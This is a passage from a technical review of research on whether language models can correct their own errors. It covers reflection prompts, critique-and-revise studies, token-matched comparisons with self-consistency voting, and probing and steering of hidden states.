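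Wording and position probably matter too. "Wait" comes straight after the error and suggests that something is wrong, so an approving sentence would follow it awkwardly. The pilot's checklist asked only general questions, which a stock approval could answer. But "Wait" doesn't work in every position. When Chen and colleagues put it before the repeated claim in a user message, it did no better than the claim alone in 10 of 12 settings. The three-part prompt falls between a cue like "Wait" and a checklist. Its reflection section keeps the model writing after the draft, but the instruction doesn't imply that there is a mistake.

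Tests on natural errors give mixed results when the model reviews its answer in a separate step. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science problems, five models without built-in reasoning made 342 answers worse and 233 better when they reviewed their work, and accuracy fell by 2.1%. More recent models can do better. *SIRIS* (2026) tested whether models could tell when an error in a simulator made a recommendation invalid, then had them review their choices in a second turn. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15.

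Tsui's benchmark can't measure how often adding "Wait" spoils a correct draft, because every item in it contains an error. Suppose the cue fixed 10% of a model's natural errors, near the top of the range Tsui found for errors shown as the user's text. If 70% of the model's drafts were correct, the cue would lower accuracy if it spoiled more than 4.3% of those correct drafts.

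## Separate critique-and-revise steps, and their results at equal cost

Most research on self-correction uses separate calls for the draft and the revision, and often another for the critique, so researchers can directly count what the revision fixes and what it breaks. A separate critique also has its own instructions and plenty of space, so the results suggest what a reflection section might achieve under good conditions.

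These results may not apply to a single pass. Many of these procedures return the draft to the model in a new prompt, and Tsui found that models correct errors more readily when the errors appear in a prompt than when they appear in the model's own turn. The procedures also take several times as many tokens as a single answer, and a developer could use those tokens in other ways.

### Where the early gains came from

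Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had four models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again using the review. Reitich later reworked this study. The table shows accuracy before any review, after one review and after two.

| Model | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.9% → 75.1% → 74.7% | 75.8% → 38.1% → 41.8% |
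| GPT-4 | 95.5% → 91.5% → 89.0% | 82.0% → 79.5% → 80.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% → 88.0% → 90.0% | 84.0% → 81.5% → 83.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0% → 43.5% → 36.5% | 64.0% → 37.5% → 36.5% |

Every model did worse after reviewing its answers. All but GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 200 questions from each set, so GPT-4 Turbo's small losses could be noise. The large drops on CommonsenseQA are far too big to be noise. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in that dataset often sound relevant, so asking a model to look for problems makes it more likely to choose one of them.

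Rewording the review prompt did not solve the problem. Asking Llama 2 to verify its answer and explain, rather than to report serious problems, reduced its first-round accuracy loss on GSM8K from 18.5 points to 4. On CommonsenseQA the same wording made things worse, and accuracy fell from 64% to 24%.

Earlier studies had reported large gains from the same kind of procedure, but they used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model reviewed an answer only if it was wrong. With that rule, Huang and colleagues also got gains, from 75.9% to 84.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo on GSM8K and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonsenseQA. Accuracy cannot fall under this rule because the model never gets a chance to change a correct answer. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, the model can also succeed by elimination. If it guessed twice among the four remaining options without repeating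 an option, it would find the right one half the time, which would raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9% without any criticism.

Other gains came from a poor first prompt. Madaan and colleagues tested Self-Refine on a task that requires the model to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts. They did not clearly state in the first prompt that the text had to include all of them, but then asked the model in the feedback prompt which ones were missing. When Huang and colleagues repeated this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, self-correction raised the share of concepts included from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they added a sentence to the first prompt asking for all the concepts, the first draft included 81.8% of them, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1%.

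A three-part prompt could benefit in the same way, because the model reads the whole prompt before drafting. If the reflection instruction named a requirement, such as including every concept, the draft itself might improve. The standard wording mentions only errors and possible improvements, so it gives the model no new information about the task.

The 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* found the same two flaws in several other well-known studies: they used correct answers in the critique-and-revise loop, and their first prompts were weak. It concluded that no earlier work had shown reliable success with prompted self-feedback on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks where checking is much easier than answering, such as combining four numbers to make 24, or producing a list whose entries the model can check one at a time, as in Chain-of-Verification.

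### Tasks with answers that are easy to check

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) followed up on that exception by testing five newer models with two protocols. In the two-step protocol, the model answers a question, then sees the question and its answer again and either keeps or revises its answer. The three-step protocol adds a written critique between these steps, in a separate call.

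The two-step tasks were three word games and Boolean satisfiability (SAT). A SAT problem lists clauses such as "*x*₁ is true or *x*₇ is false", and the model must set the variables so that every clause holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the clauses. The three-step tasks were the reasoning puzzles of BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic problems.

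Scores rose in 31 of the 35 combinations of model and task, with the largest gains on SAT. These results are very different from those of 2023. Stav and colleagues also published how many answers changed in each direction, as shares of all items. Dividing the share corrected by the share of drafts that were wrong gives the fix rate, and dividing the share made wrong by the share of drafts that were right gives the break rate.

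| Model | SAT accuracy | Fix rate | Break rate | BBEH multiple-choice accuracy | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 50% | 6% | 27.8% → 26.5% | 12% | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 74% | 0% | 35.0% → 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 68% | under 1% | 39.0% → 42.8% | 11% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 58% | under 1% | 42.0% → 47.8% | 27% | 23% |
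| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 100% | 0% | 84.0% → 85.1% | 25% | 3% |

On the BBEH multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed wrong answers on 12.75% of all items and broke right answers on 13.25%, so its accuracy fell from 35.00% to 34.50%. About one item in four switched between right and wrong. Haiku fixed 19.6% of its initially wrong answers, just below the 20.4% it needed to break even. On SAT, no model broke more than 2.1% of all items.

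Much of the success on SAT probably came from mechanically checking the clauses one by one, which only the second prompt told the model to do. The first prompt also explained when a clause holds, but then asked the model to analyse the formula and give an assignment that satisfied every clause. As with the 20 to 30 concepts, a better first prompt might have produced part of the gain. A single prompt that asked for an assignment, a clause-by-clause check and a corrected assignment would resemble the three-part prompt, but Stav and colleagues did not test one.

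The BBEH results have a more serious problem. The first prompt included an instruction to give a short answer, or one letter on the multiple-choice questions, but no instruction to reason. The revision prompt included permission to think step by step. A gain could therefore come from the model reasoning about the question for the first time.

The results for the 23 kinds of BBEH puzzle fit this suspicion. Stav and colleagues had two language models rate each kind for how much reasoning it takes and how easy its answers are to check. The average gain rose with both ratings (rank correlations of 0.54 for reasoning and 0.65 for ease of checking). The largest gain, 16.2 points, was on logic puzzles rated 97 out of 100 for reasoning but only 36 for ease of checking. Movie recommendations, which were rated low on both, lost 4.3 points.

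The questions from Humanity's Last Exam are a cleaner test because their first prompt did ask for step-by-step reasoning. All five models improved, by 1.2 to 7.0 points, though only the gains of DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite were significant. However, these gains don't seem to come mainly from checking. Haiku got 11% of the questions right at first, but its second answer was right on only 23% of those, compared with 12% of the questions it had first got wrong. The 23% is based on only about 22 questions, but the comparison suggests that Haiku was mostly answering afresh.

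In two of the word games, the revision prompt attributed the model's own guess to "another player". Given Tsui's findings, this wording may have made the models more critical than they would be of text in their own turn. Criticism did not always help. In Codenames, where the model gives a one-word clue for three target words, Haiku replaced 98.7% of its clues and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889.

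### Breaking the same rule again

Many requests have no single right answer but come with rules the response must follow. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) had eight models write items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychology test where each question has a tempting wrong answer and a right one that takes more thought. The items had to be clear, need only simple mathematics and differ from published test items. In half the sessions the models invented them, and in the other half they looked for existing trick questions from outside the test.

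Three language models marked the items, and an item failed if any of them objected. The tested model then explained what had gone wrong, wrote itself advice in the form of an explanation, instructions or keywords, and tried again with that advice in the prompt. In a control condition, it replaced the failed items without advice.

Averaged over the four conditions, the share of valid items rose from 23.0% to 44.1% after the retry. But the models retried only the items that had failed, so a valid item could not become invalid. This has the same effect as using the answer key to decide when to stop. About 27% of the failed items passed on the retry, not much more than the 23% of all items that passed on the first attempt. The retry pass rate was lower than the first-attempt rate for invented items (13% against 17%) and higher for trick questions (44% against 29%). The comparison is rough because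 the failed items came disproportionately from sessions that had gone badly.

In the control condition, models retried without advice and did about as well as when they retried with instructions or keywords. Explanations did better overall, but their advantage was not significant in six of the eight models. The five reasoning models gained about as much as the other three.

Weatherhead and colleagues also checked which rule each failed retry broke. In 484 of 567 cases (85.4%), the retry repeated the same kind of violation as before. That is about 11 points above the 74.7% expected by chance, which is high because most failures were of a few common kinds. The models' marking was also imperfect, agreeing only moderately with that of human annotators.

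A reflection can include a rule that the answer still breaks. In one example, OpenAI's o4-mini chose a well-known puzzle about lily pads spreading across a lake. Its reasoning included the rule against copying items from the test, but wrongly concluded that the puzzle was not one of them. After reflecting, it gave the same puzzle with the same justification.

### Comparing methods at equal cost

A procedure with three rounds of critique and revision makes seven calls to the model, so any gain may come from the extra attempts. In *Enhancing Reasoning Accuracy in Large Language Models During Inference Time* (2026), critique and revision raised a small model's accuracy from 47.2% to 50.6%, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the critique from the effect of a second attempt.

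Self-consistency offers a yardstick because it turns extra tokens into accuracy with no critique at all. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one with probability 0.7. The majority of three independent samples is then right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

If the model is right with probability 0.4, the same vote lowers the probability of a right answer to 0.352. Voting makes the model's most likely answer even more likely, so it helps on a test if that answer is right on most questions.

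Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, applied this test to several popular methods, with a limit of 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. The methods included debate between copies of a model and Reflexion, in which the model judges its own answer and, if it finds the answer wrong, writes a reflection and tries again. Self-consistency beat both on four of five datasets and did about as well on the fifth, HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several sources. Wang and colleagues found that the debaters' answers became less varied with each round because each copy had read the others' answers, and voting helps little when the copies repeat one another. Huang and colleagues had also found that debate did worse than voting on GSM8K, where nine responses produced by debate scored 83.0% and a vote over nine independent ones scored 88.2%.

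In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) points out that Wang and colleagues used only 100 questions per dataset and gave no confidence intervals. He repeated the comparison with seven methods and three Qwen2.5 models (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters), using 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500.

Mirzaei measured the average number of tokens the model generated per question with each method, including critiques and reflections that a user would never see. The baseline was self-consistency, which takes the most common answer from several chains of thought. He sampled 16 chains per question, then repeatedly drew between 1 and 16 of them and recorded the tokens used, which gave a curve of accuracy against tokens. He compared each method with the point on the curve that used the same number of tokens, interpolating linearly where necessary. On MATH-500, for example, the 7B model scored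 66.7% with Self-Refine, using 2,627 tokens per question. Self-consistency scored 73.0% with the same number of tokens, a difference of −6.3 points for Self-Refine (95% confidence interval −11.1 to −2.0).

The table gives these differences, in points, for the three methods that have the model inspect its own output and for Plan-and-Solve, which does not.

| Method | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 3B, GSM8K | 3B, MATH-500 | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH-500 |
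|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | −6.3 | −6.3 | −4.7 | −5.1 | −3.6 | −6.3 |
| Reflexion, forced to retry | −5.0 | −9.0 | −5.3 | −4.2 | −5.5 | −10.1 |
| Model picks the best of eight | −7.7 | −8.1 | −4.9 | −14.1 | −2.6 | −2.4 |
| Plan-and-Solve | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.7 | +4.9 | not tested | not tested |

All 18 comparisons that involve self-inspection are negative. Across all 36 comparisons, no method was significantly better than self-consistency. In ten of them, the method was significantly worse after a correction for testing several methods on the same model and benchmark. Only two of those ten results remain significant under a stricter correction for all 36 tests.

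In five of the six settings, Self-Refine had exactly the same accuracy as a single chain of thought, for example 66.7% on MATH-500 with the 7B model. Both methods started from the same prompt and always picked the most likely token, so Self-Refine's draft should have been that same chain of thought. Three rounds of critique and revision therefore either left the answers unchanged or fixed as many as they broke. Self-Refine fell behind because the same tokens would have raised accuracy if used for more samples.

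Having a model pick the best of eight samples shows most clearly how well it judges its own work. Mirzaei compared the model's pick with the most common answer among the same eight samples. With the 1.5B model, choosing the most common answer was better by 8.0 points on GSM8K and 11.3 on MATH-500. With the 7B model, the differences were only 2.0 and 1.3 points, and neither was significant. The gap narrowed mainly because the larger model's pick differed from the most common answer less often, on 8 of 150 GSM8K questions compared with 30 for the smallest model. In the few cases where the 7B model's pick differed from the most common answer and one of the two was right, the model's pick was right only 20% of the time on GSM8K and 33% on MATH-500. Self-Refine and forced Reflexion remained significantly worse than self-consistency at 7B.

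Mirzaei added the forced version of Reflexion. Under the original rules, the model reflects only if it judges its answer wrong. The 1.5B model judged its answer right on every question, so the method amounted to a single chain of thought followed by a short approval. A three-part prompt prevents the model from skipping the reflection, but the model can still approve every answer.

Plan-and-Solve is closer in form to the three-part prompt because it uses a single call. It cost only slightly more than a plain chain of thought, and none of its four differences was significant. This suggests that extra structure within one response can add little cost and do no harm. However, Plan-and-Solve has no reflection section, so the result doesn't show what adding one would do.

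The limit of 1,024 tokens per call affects the MATH-500 results. It cut off some long solutions, which hurts a method with one final response more than a vote that needs only some of its samples to finish. Among the questions that every method completed, Self-Refine's deficit with the 7B model shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points and was no longer significant, while letting the model pick from eight samples came out 2.7 points ahead of self-consistency. That subset leaves out many of the hardest problems, so it doesn't settle the matter either. All the models were small by current standards, and a stronger model may be a better critic.

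### Reflection rounds and thinking budgets

Butler, Kozodoi and colleagues (2025), at Amazon Web Services and Zalando, reported much larger gains in *Finding the Sweet Spot*. They tested ten models with no reflection, one round and three rounds. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they also tried built-in reasoning, capped at 1,024 or 4,096 tokens. On 100 problems from MATH-500, one round of reflection raised the accuracy of Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, from 22% to 71%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 74% to 86% after one round and 88% after three.

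The wording of the prompts could explain the gain. The first prompt asked only for the answer, in tags. The "reflection" prompt told the model to repeat its answer "by thinking step by step" and did not mention errors. The experiment therefore comes close to comparing a direct answer with a chain of thought, and a gain of this kind would largely disappear if the first prompt asked for reasoning, as the three-part prompt does.

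Other results in the study support this reading. In mathematics, most models gained little from the second and third rounds, when they had already reasoned. In the mathematics runs that Butler and colleagues traced answer by answer, no right answer ever became wrong, perhaps because the prompt didn't suggest that answers might be wrong. For database queries, the first prompt did require written reasoning, and reflection changed most models' scores by only a few per cent, often downwards. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

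The comparison with thinking budgets is more useful for deciding how to use tokens. In mathematics, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 93% with the larger budget, higher than with three rounds of reflection, at about 2.2 cents and 28 seconds per problem. With the smaller budget, it did worse than with one round of reflection that took about as long. On database queries, three rounds of reflection beat both budgets but took more than 35 seconds. The study has no self-consistency baseline, so it doesn't show whether voting would have beaten both reflection and thinking.

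It also includes a commercial test at Zalando's shopping club, which used reflection with feedback from a judge model to adapt marketing texts for different countries under written guidelines. Copywriters who did not know which texts had gone through reflection found 46 problems in the French versions with reflection and 384 in those without it. In the Spanish versions they found 30 and 49. A critic that checks text against explicit guidelines may have a clearer basis for criticism than one that rereads a calculation, although here the feedback came from a separate judging step.

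### Counting the tokens of a three-part response

To compare the three-part prompt with another method at equal token use, a developer must count everything the model generates, including the thinking and reflection that software such as optillm then discards. Suppose the thinking section averages 320 tokens, the reflection 210, and the output and all the tags together 70, for a total of 600. If a plain chain of thought uses 300 tokens, the developer could generate two of them with the same number of tokens.

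However, two samples are no better than one if the software must pick at random when the answers differ. Voting starts to help with a third sample, which would bring the total to 900 tokens. The developer can get some of that benefit with an average of 600 tokens per question by sampling three answers on a random half of the questions and one on the rest. The accuracies below are invented.

| Use of tokens | Tokens per question | Accuracy |
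|---|---|---|
| One plain chain of thought | 300 | 70% |
| Two chains, random choice if they differ | 600 | 70% |
| Three chains and a vote | 900 | 76% |
| Three chains on half the questions, one on the rest | 600 | 73% |
| Three-part response | 600 | 72% |

The three-part prompt beats a plain chain of thought by 2 points here, but loses by 1 point to a mixture that uses the same number of tokens on average. If the reflection averaged only 60 tokens, the response would use 450. With that many tokens per question, the developer could run three chains on only a quarter of the questions, which would score 71.5%, slightly below the three-part prompt if it still scored 72%. A short reflection therefore has to improve accuracy very little to be worth its tokens, while one in which the model solves the whole problem again has to do better than a vote among full chains.

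The count should come from the developer's own model and questions, and it should include responses that were cut off at the length limit. With a reasoning model, it should also include the built-in reasoning, even if the provider hides it. Time can also matter, because the model can generate three samples in parallel but must write the three sections one after another. A vote therefore takes about as long as the slowest sample. Voting also needs answers that software can compare. Essays and marketing texts have no most common answer, so for them the fairer comparison is with a second draft and some way of choosing between the two.

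## Evidence from inside the model

Output scores don't show whether a model has an internal signal that its draft is wrong but doesn't mention it, or whether a sensible reflection has any influence on the answer. Researchers can investigate both questions in models with public weights by reading the numbers a model computes as it writes, and by changing those numbers or the text itself. No study described here used the three-part prompt, so the results show what can happen within a single pass but not what effect that prompt has.

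A language model processes text in layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands long, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states to predict something, such as whether an answer is right. In steering, researchers add a chosen list of numbers, called a direction, to the hidden states as the model writes and see whether its behaviour changes.

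Most of these studies score probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

### Probes for a wrong draft

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split the output of six reasoning models into segments that each ended in an intermediate answer. They then trained probes to predict from the last hidden state of each segment whether its answer was correct. Each probe scored above 0.7 on new questions from its training benchmark, and the probe for one 32-billion-parameter model scored above 0.9 on AIME. The probes transferred less well to other subjects. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.80 on harder mathematics but only 0.56 on logic puzzles.

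The signal was much weaker in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary model, than in a reasoning model built on the same base. This matters because people are most likely to use a three-part prompt with ordinary models.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger signal in some ordinary models. The paper's probe scored 0.95 for Qwen2.5-3B on 200 new mathematics problems, and between 0.72 and 0.85 for the four other models with held-out results. The models' stated confidence was far less informative, averaging 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones.

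However, a probe can score well by recognising hard problems, so the researchers sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Qwen2.5-3B produced both kinds for only 18 problems, and the probe's scores for the two kinds differed by 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65. For Qwen2.5-14B the difference was 0.13, or an AUROC of about 0.54. A model could use a problem's difficulty to flag risky questions, but to tell a good solution from a bad one it would need the weaker signal that separates solutions to the same problem.

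Much of the signal that probes find in hidden states may also be present in the written reasoning. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained probes on two Qwen3 reasoning models and scored 0.81 on both. A classifier using eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model checked or backtracked, scored 0.78 on the smaller model and 0.77 on the larger. Yuan and colleagues had found a wider gap, with 0.79 for the probe and 0.59 for the text, but they compared only the first step of each solution and used a simpler text classifier.

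A critic also has to find the error. Subhnil and colleagues sampled many continuations from points along each wrong solution to find the step after which the model almost never reached the right answer. When a single such step had spoiled the larger model's solution, the probe still rated the solution as probably right 81% of the time, compared with 47% for wrong solutions that the model could still have rescued. No single probe located the fatal step better than a rule based only on the solution's length, although an average of five probes beat that rule in one of two set-ups.

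### Whether the model uses the signal

Models seem to leave some of this information unused during ordinary generation. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the reasoning as soon as their probe rated an answer as very likely correct, the models used up to 24% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. Without this intervention, the models kept writing after their hidden states indicated a right answer.

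It is harder to turn the signal into corrections. Yuan and colleagues tried four ways with Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters:

- Steering away from the error direction raised accuracy by at most 4 points, and the strongest setting lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 6.
- Using the probe to choose among 12 solutions gave the smaller model 62% accuracy, compared with 75% for a majority vote.
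- Asking the models to revise every answer lowered accuracy by 3 points. Asking them to revise only the wrong ones raised it by 1 point.
- Replacing hidden states in a wrong solution with those from a right one lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to 35%. Blending the two equally lowered it to zero.

The revision test most closely resembles a reflection section. The models started at 60% and 70% accuracy, and revising only their wrong answers raised accuracy by 1 point, which implies that they fixed roughly 2.5% and 3.3% of their errors. Even a perfect error detector would have helped these models little, because they could rarely correct the errors it found.

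Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". The replacement test is weak support for this, because incoherent output shows only that the operation damaged the model. In the same set of tests, subtracting the error direction raised the larger model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. The published percentages fit a sample of about 15 problems, so the increase may be only two more correct answers, but the result is not a clear failure either.

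A model can hold the right answer internally while giving a wrong one. In one test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), with about 50 possible answers, a probe recovered the right answer in 73.9% of the cases where the model had chosen wrongly. *HSRM* (2026) trains a separate verifier on hidden states. The three-part prompt has no such component, so any internal signal has to influence the words of the reflection or the output directly.

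### Computing by one route and checking by another

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, offer a possible reason why a model can calculate correctly and still approve a wrong calculation. They gave four small models short solutions such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", followed by the start of a sentence judging the solution, and checked whether the models continued with a word like "valid" or one like "invalid".

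When the error appeared in only one of the two places, the models correctly classified between 59% and 99% of matched pairs of right and wrong solutions. When the same wrong number appeared in both, Qwen2.5-1.5B classified only 12% correctly, although all four models could compute the sum without error.

The researchers traced the checking to attention heads, components that relate one part of the text to another. Certain heads in the lower and middle layers compared the digits in the two places, so a repeated error produced no mismatch. The correct sum became readable only in higher layers, too late for this comparison. When the researchers copied a hidden state from layer 22 back into layer 1, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 points.

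This may explain confirmatory reflections like the one in Run B of the bakery example, where the model wrote 74 twice and then found no errors. A written recalculation, as in Run A, could avoid the problem because every layer can use the written sum when the model processes the next token. Bertolazzi and colleagues did not test that. Their models had to give a verdict immediately, on sums of two single-digit numbers, and none had more than 4 billion parameters.

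### Steering towards reflection

Chang, Lee and Wu (2025), in *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models*, looked for a latent direction that corresponds to reflection. They took GSM8K problems with deliberately flawed solutions and added one word or symbol at the end. Some additions were meant to prompt reflection, some were neutral and some were meant to prompt an immediate answer. The flawed solutions did not come from the tested model, and the researchers explicitly excluded self-critique from their study.

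| Text added | Purpose | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Alternatively" | Invite reflection | 47.0% | 68.4% |
| "Wait" | Invite reflection | 36.0% | 58.7% |
| "Check" | Invite reflection | 36.3% | 53.7% |
| "%" | Neutral | 27.8% | 42.8% |
| "#" | Neutral | 28.1% | 32.7% |
| "Answer" | Demand an answer | 3.7% | 15.7% |

Chang and colleagues extracted a direction by recording the hidden state at the added word, averaging it over many problems, and subtracting the average for one group of words from the average for another. They then added this direction to the hidden state at the same position in one layer. Steering towards reflection generally raised accuracy after "Answer" or a neutral marker, but by less than writing an explicit cue did. Steering away from reflection lowered accuracy after "Wait", and these drops were larger than the gains. The researchers conclude that reflection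 is easier to suppress than to induce.

As with the words Tsui added, the effect may come less from criticism than from making the model keep working. "Additionally", which expresses no doubt, scored 44.2% on Qwen and 57.4% on Gemma in a related test, about as well as the reflection cues. Some of the flawed solutions stop a step early. One correctly finds that Janet has 9 eggs left to sell at $2 each, then gives her earnings as $9. A model can get this right by finishing the calculation, without noticing a mistake. The scoring also counted a response as right if any number in it matched the correct answer, which favours longer responses.

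In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models reflect before anyone trains them to. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B reflected in only 0.6% of responses. When the researchers gave it reasoning written by a related reasoning model, cut off just before that model wrote "wait", it reflected in 18.6% of cases. This shows that Qwen could reflect in the right context, but it was again reacting to another model's work, and the count does not measure whether its reflections were correct.

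For their direction, Zhu and colleagues compared hidden states at tokens just before "wait" with those at the same kinds of token, such as full stops, where no reflection followed. If **v** is the direction and **h** a hidden state, steering replaces **h** with

**h** + α**v**⟨**h**, **v**⟩,

where ⟨**h**, **v**⟩ measures how far **h** already points along **v**. A positive α amplifies that part of the hidden state and a negative α reduces it. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, with average response length in tokens in brackets.

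| Model | Unchanged | "Wait" added | Steered towards reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.8% (1,294) | 46.0% (3,986) | 56.8% (2,671) |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 44.0% (1,613) | 40.1% (3,771) | 57.7% (2,887) |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (distilled) | 92.7% (3,585) | 93.1% (7,111) | 93.5% (8,959) |

Steering toward reflection helped the two ordinary models far more than adding "Wait" did, and it produced shorter responses. It helped the reasoning model little and made its responses two and a half times as long. Steering that model away from reflection reduced its responses to 2,439 tokens and its accuracy to 91.2%.

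Zhu and colleagues did not record draft answers, so the gains could come from better first attempts or from more reasoning. Steering may also have changed how often responses were unfinished or unreadable to the scoring software. There were probably many such responses on GPQA Diamond, where three of the five models scored between 5.7% and 16.2% without steering, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

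Both papers show that moving a model's hidden states along a direction can change its behaviour. To show that a written instruction works through the same direction, a researcher would have to measure how far the hidden states move along it when the instruction is in the prompt.

### Reasoning written after the answer is settled

A reflection can add little if the model's answer was fixed before it began to reason. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five ordinary models on questions with two possible answers. They trained probes on the hidden state at the last token before the reasoning to predict the answer the model would give after it.

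The predictions were nearly perfect when the task was to spot anachronisms or judge social behaviour, with AUROCs of at least 0.988. AUROCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 for questions about sports and from 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction, where written reasoning also improved accuracy the most. The models therefore seem to reach their answers early on easy questions and during the written reasoning on harder ones.

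Steering along the probe's direction often flipped the answer, and the reasoning changed to match. One steered model justified its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. A reflection could defend a settled answer in the same way. But the researchers steered at every token after the prompt, so the flips don't show that the answer was fixed from the start.

A model can also change its early answer. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers. But replacing it with misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers about anachronisms in every model. The models did not need their reasoning to answer these questions, but they often followed bad reasoning.

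### Altering the written reasoning

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly, corrupted one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue the same generation. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B on GSM8K, on the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU, and on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

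| Benchmark | Right answer, error not mentioned | Right answer after an explicit correction | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BBH | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Planted errors did more harm on tasks that were harder for the model. Changing numbers led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time on BBH's multistep arithmetic, about 16 times as often as on GSM8K, so the kind of error was not the main reason for the difference. Reflection is most needed on hard questions, where the model was most likely to build on the error.

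The first two columns are less reliable than the third because another language model sorted the right answers. When Jia and Mu varied that model's instructions, the share of answers with no mention of the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Human annotators found that the published labels overstated explicit corrections. On GSM8K, at least, the model almost always recovered without mentioning the mistake. Chen and colleagues found the same for errors in a model's own reasoning.

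A model that silently recovers from a corrupted step may have ignored only that step and relied on the question and the other steps, though Jia and Mu take silent recovery as a sign that the model ignores its reasoning on easy tasks. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) also found that deleting or replacing a single step had little effect, which it attributes to redundancy in the reasoning.

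Reasoning models recover more reliably. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted wrong steps, false facts, random characters and unrelated text into the reasoning of nine such models. The models usually still reached the right answer, though the researchers had chosen only problems that all nine could solve. Expressions of doubt became more common just after an interruption, and the increase was slightly larger in responses that ended correctly.

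Paraphrasing all the reasoning up to a given point did more consistent harm than inserting errors. It cut the share of sentences expressing doubt from 15.3% to about 7%, and most models then wrote much less. This suggests that expressing doubt helps a model keep checking, but the paraphrase changed far more text than the other interventions, so the loss of doubt may not be the only cause. Adding "Wait" after a wrong step improved recovery by less than 1 point on logic tasks, which fits Tsui's finding that reasoning models have little or no blind spot.

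Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, tried to allow for redundancy. They slightly altered the numbers in one step and measured the change in the probability of the model's original answer, once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps altered too. A step's score is

½(|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|).

On a set of competition mathematics problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% of those written by Qwen3.6-35B had almost no measurable effect (a score of 0.005 or less), and some of these steps were self-checks. In one example, Zhao and colleagues corrupted the earlier steps but left a correct check in place, and the model still gave a wrong answer. Steering could make a model use a check that it had ignored. A correct written reflection can therefore fail to affect the output, although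 the researchers do not report how often this happens with self-checks overall.

### Applying these methods to the three-part prompt

A researcher could collect draft answers in separate copies of the runs and train a probe on the hidden states just before the reflection to predict which drafts are right. The researcher could then compare the probe's predictions with the reflection's written verdicts on new questions, using several drafts per question to control for difficulty. If the probe separated right drafts from wrong ones much better than the written verdicts did, the hidden states would contain information about correctness that was missing from the reflection.

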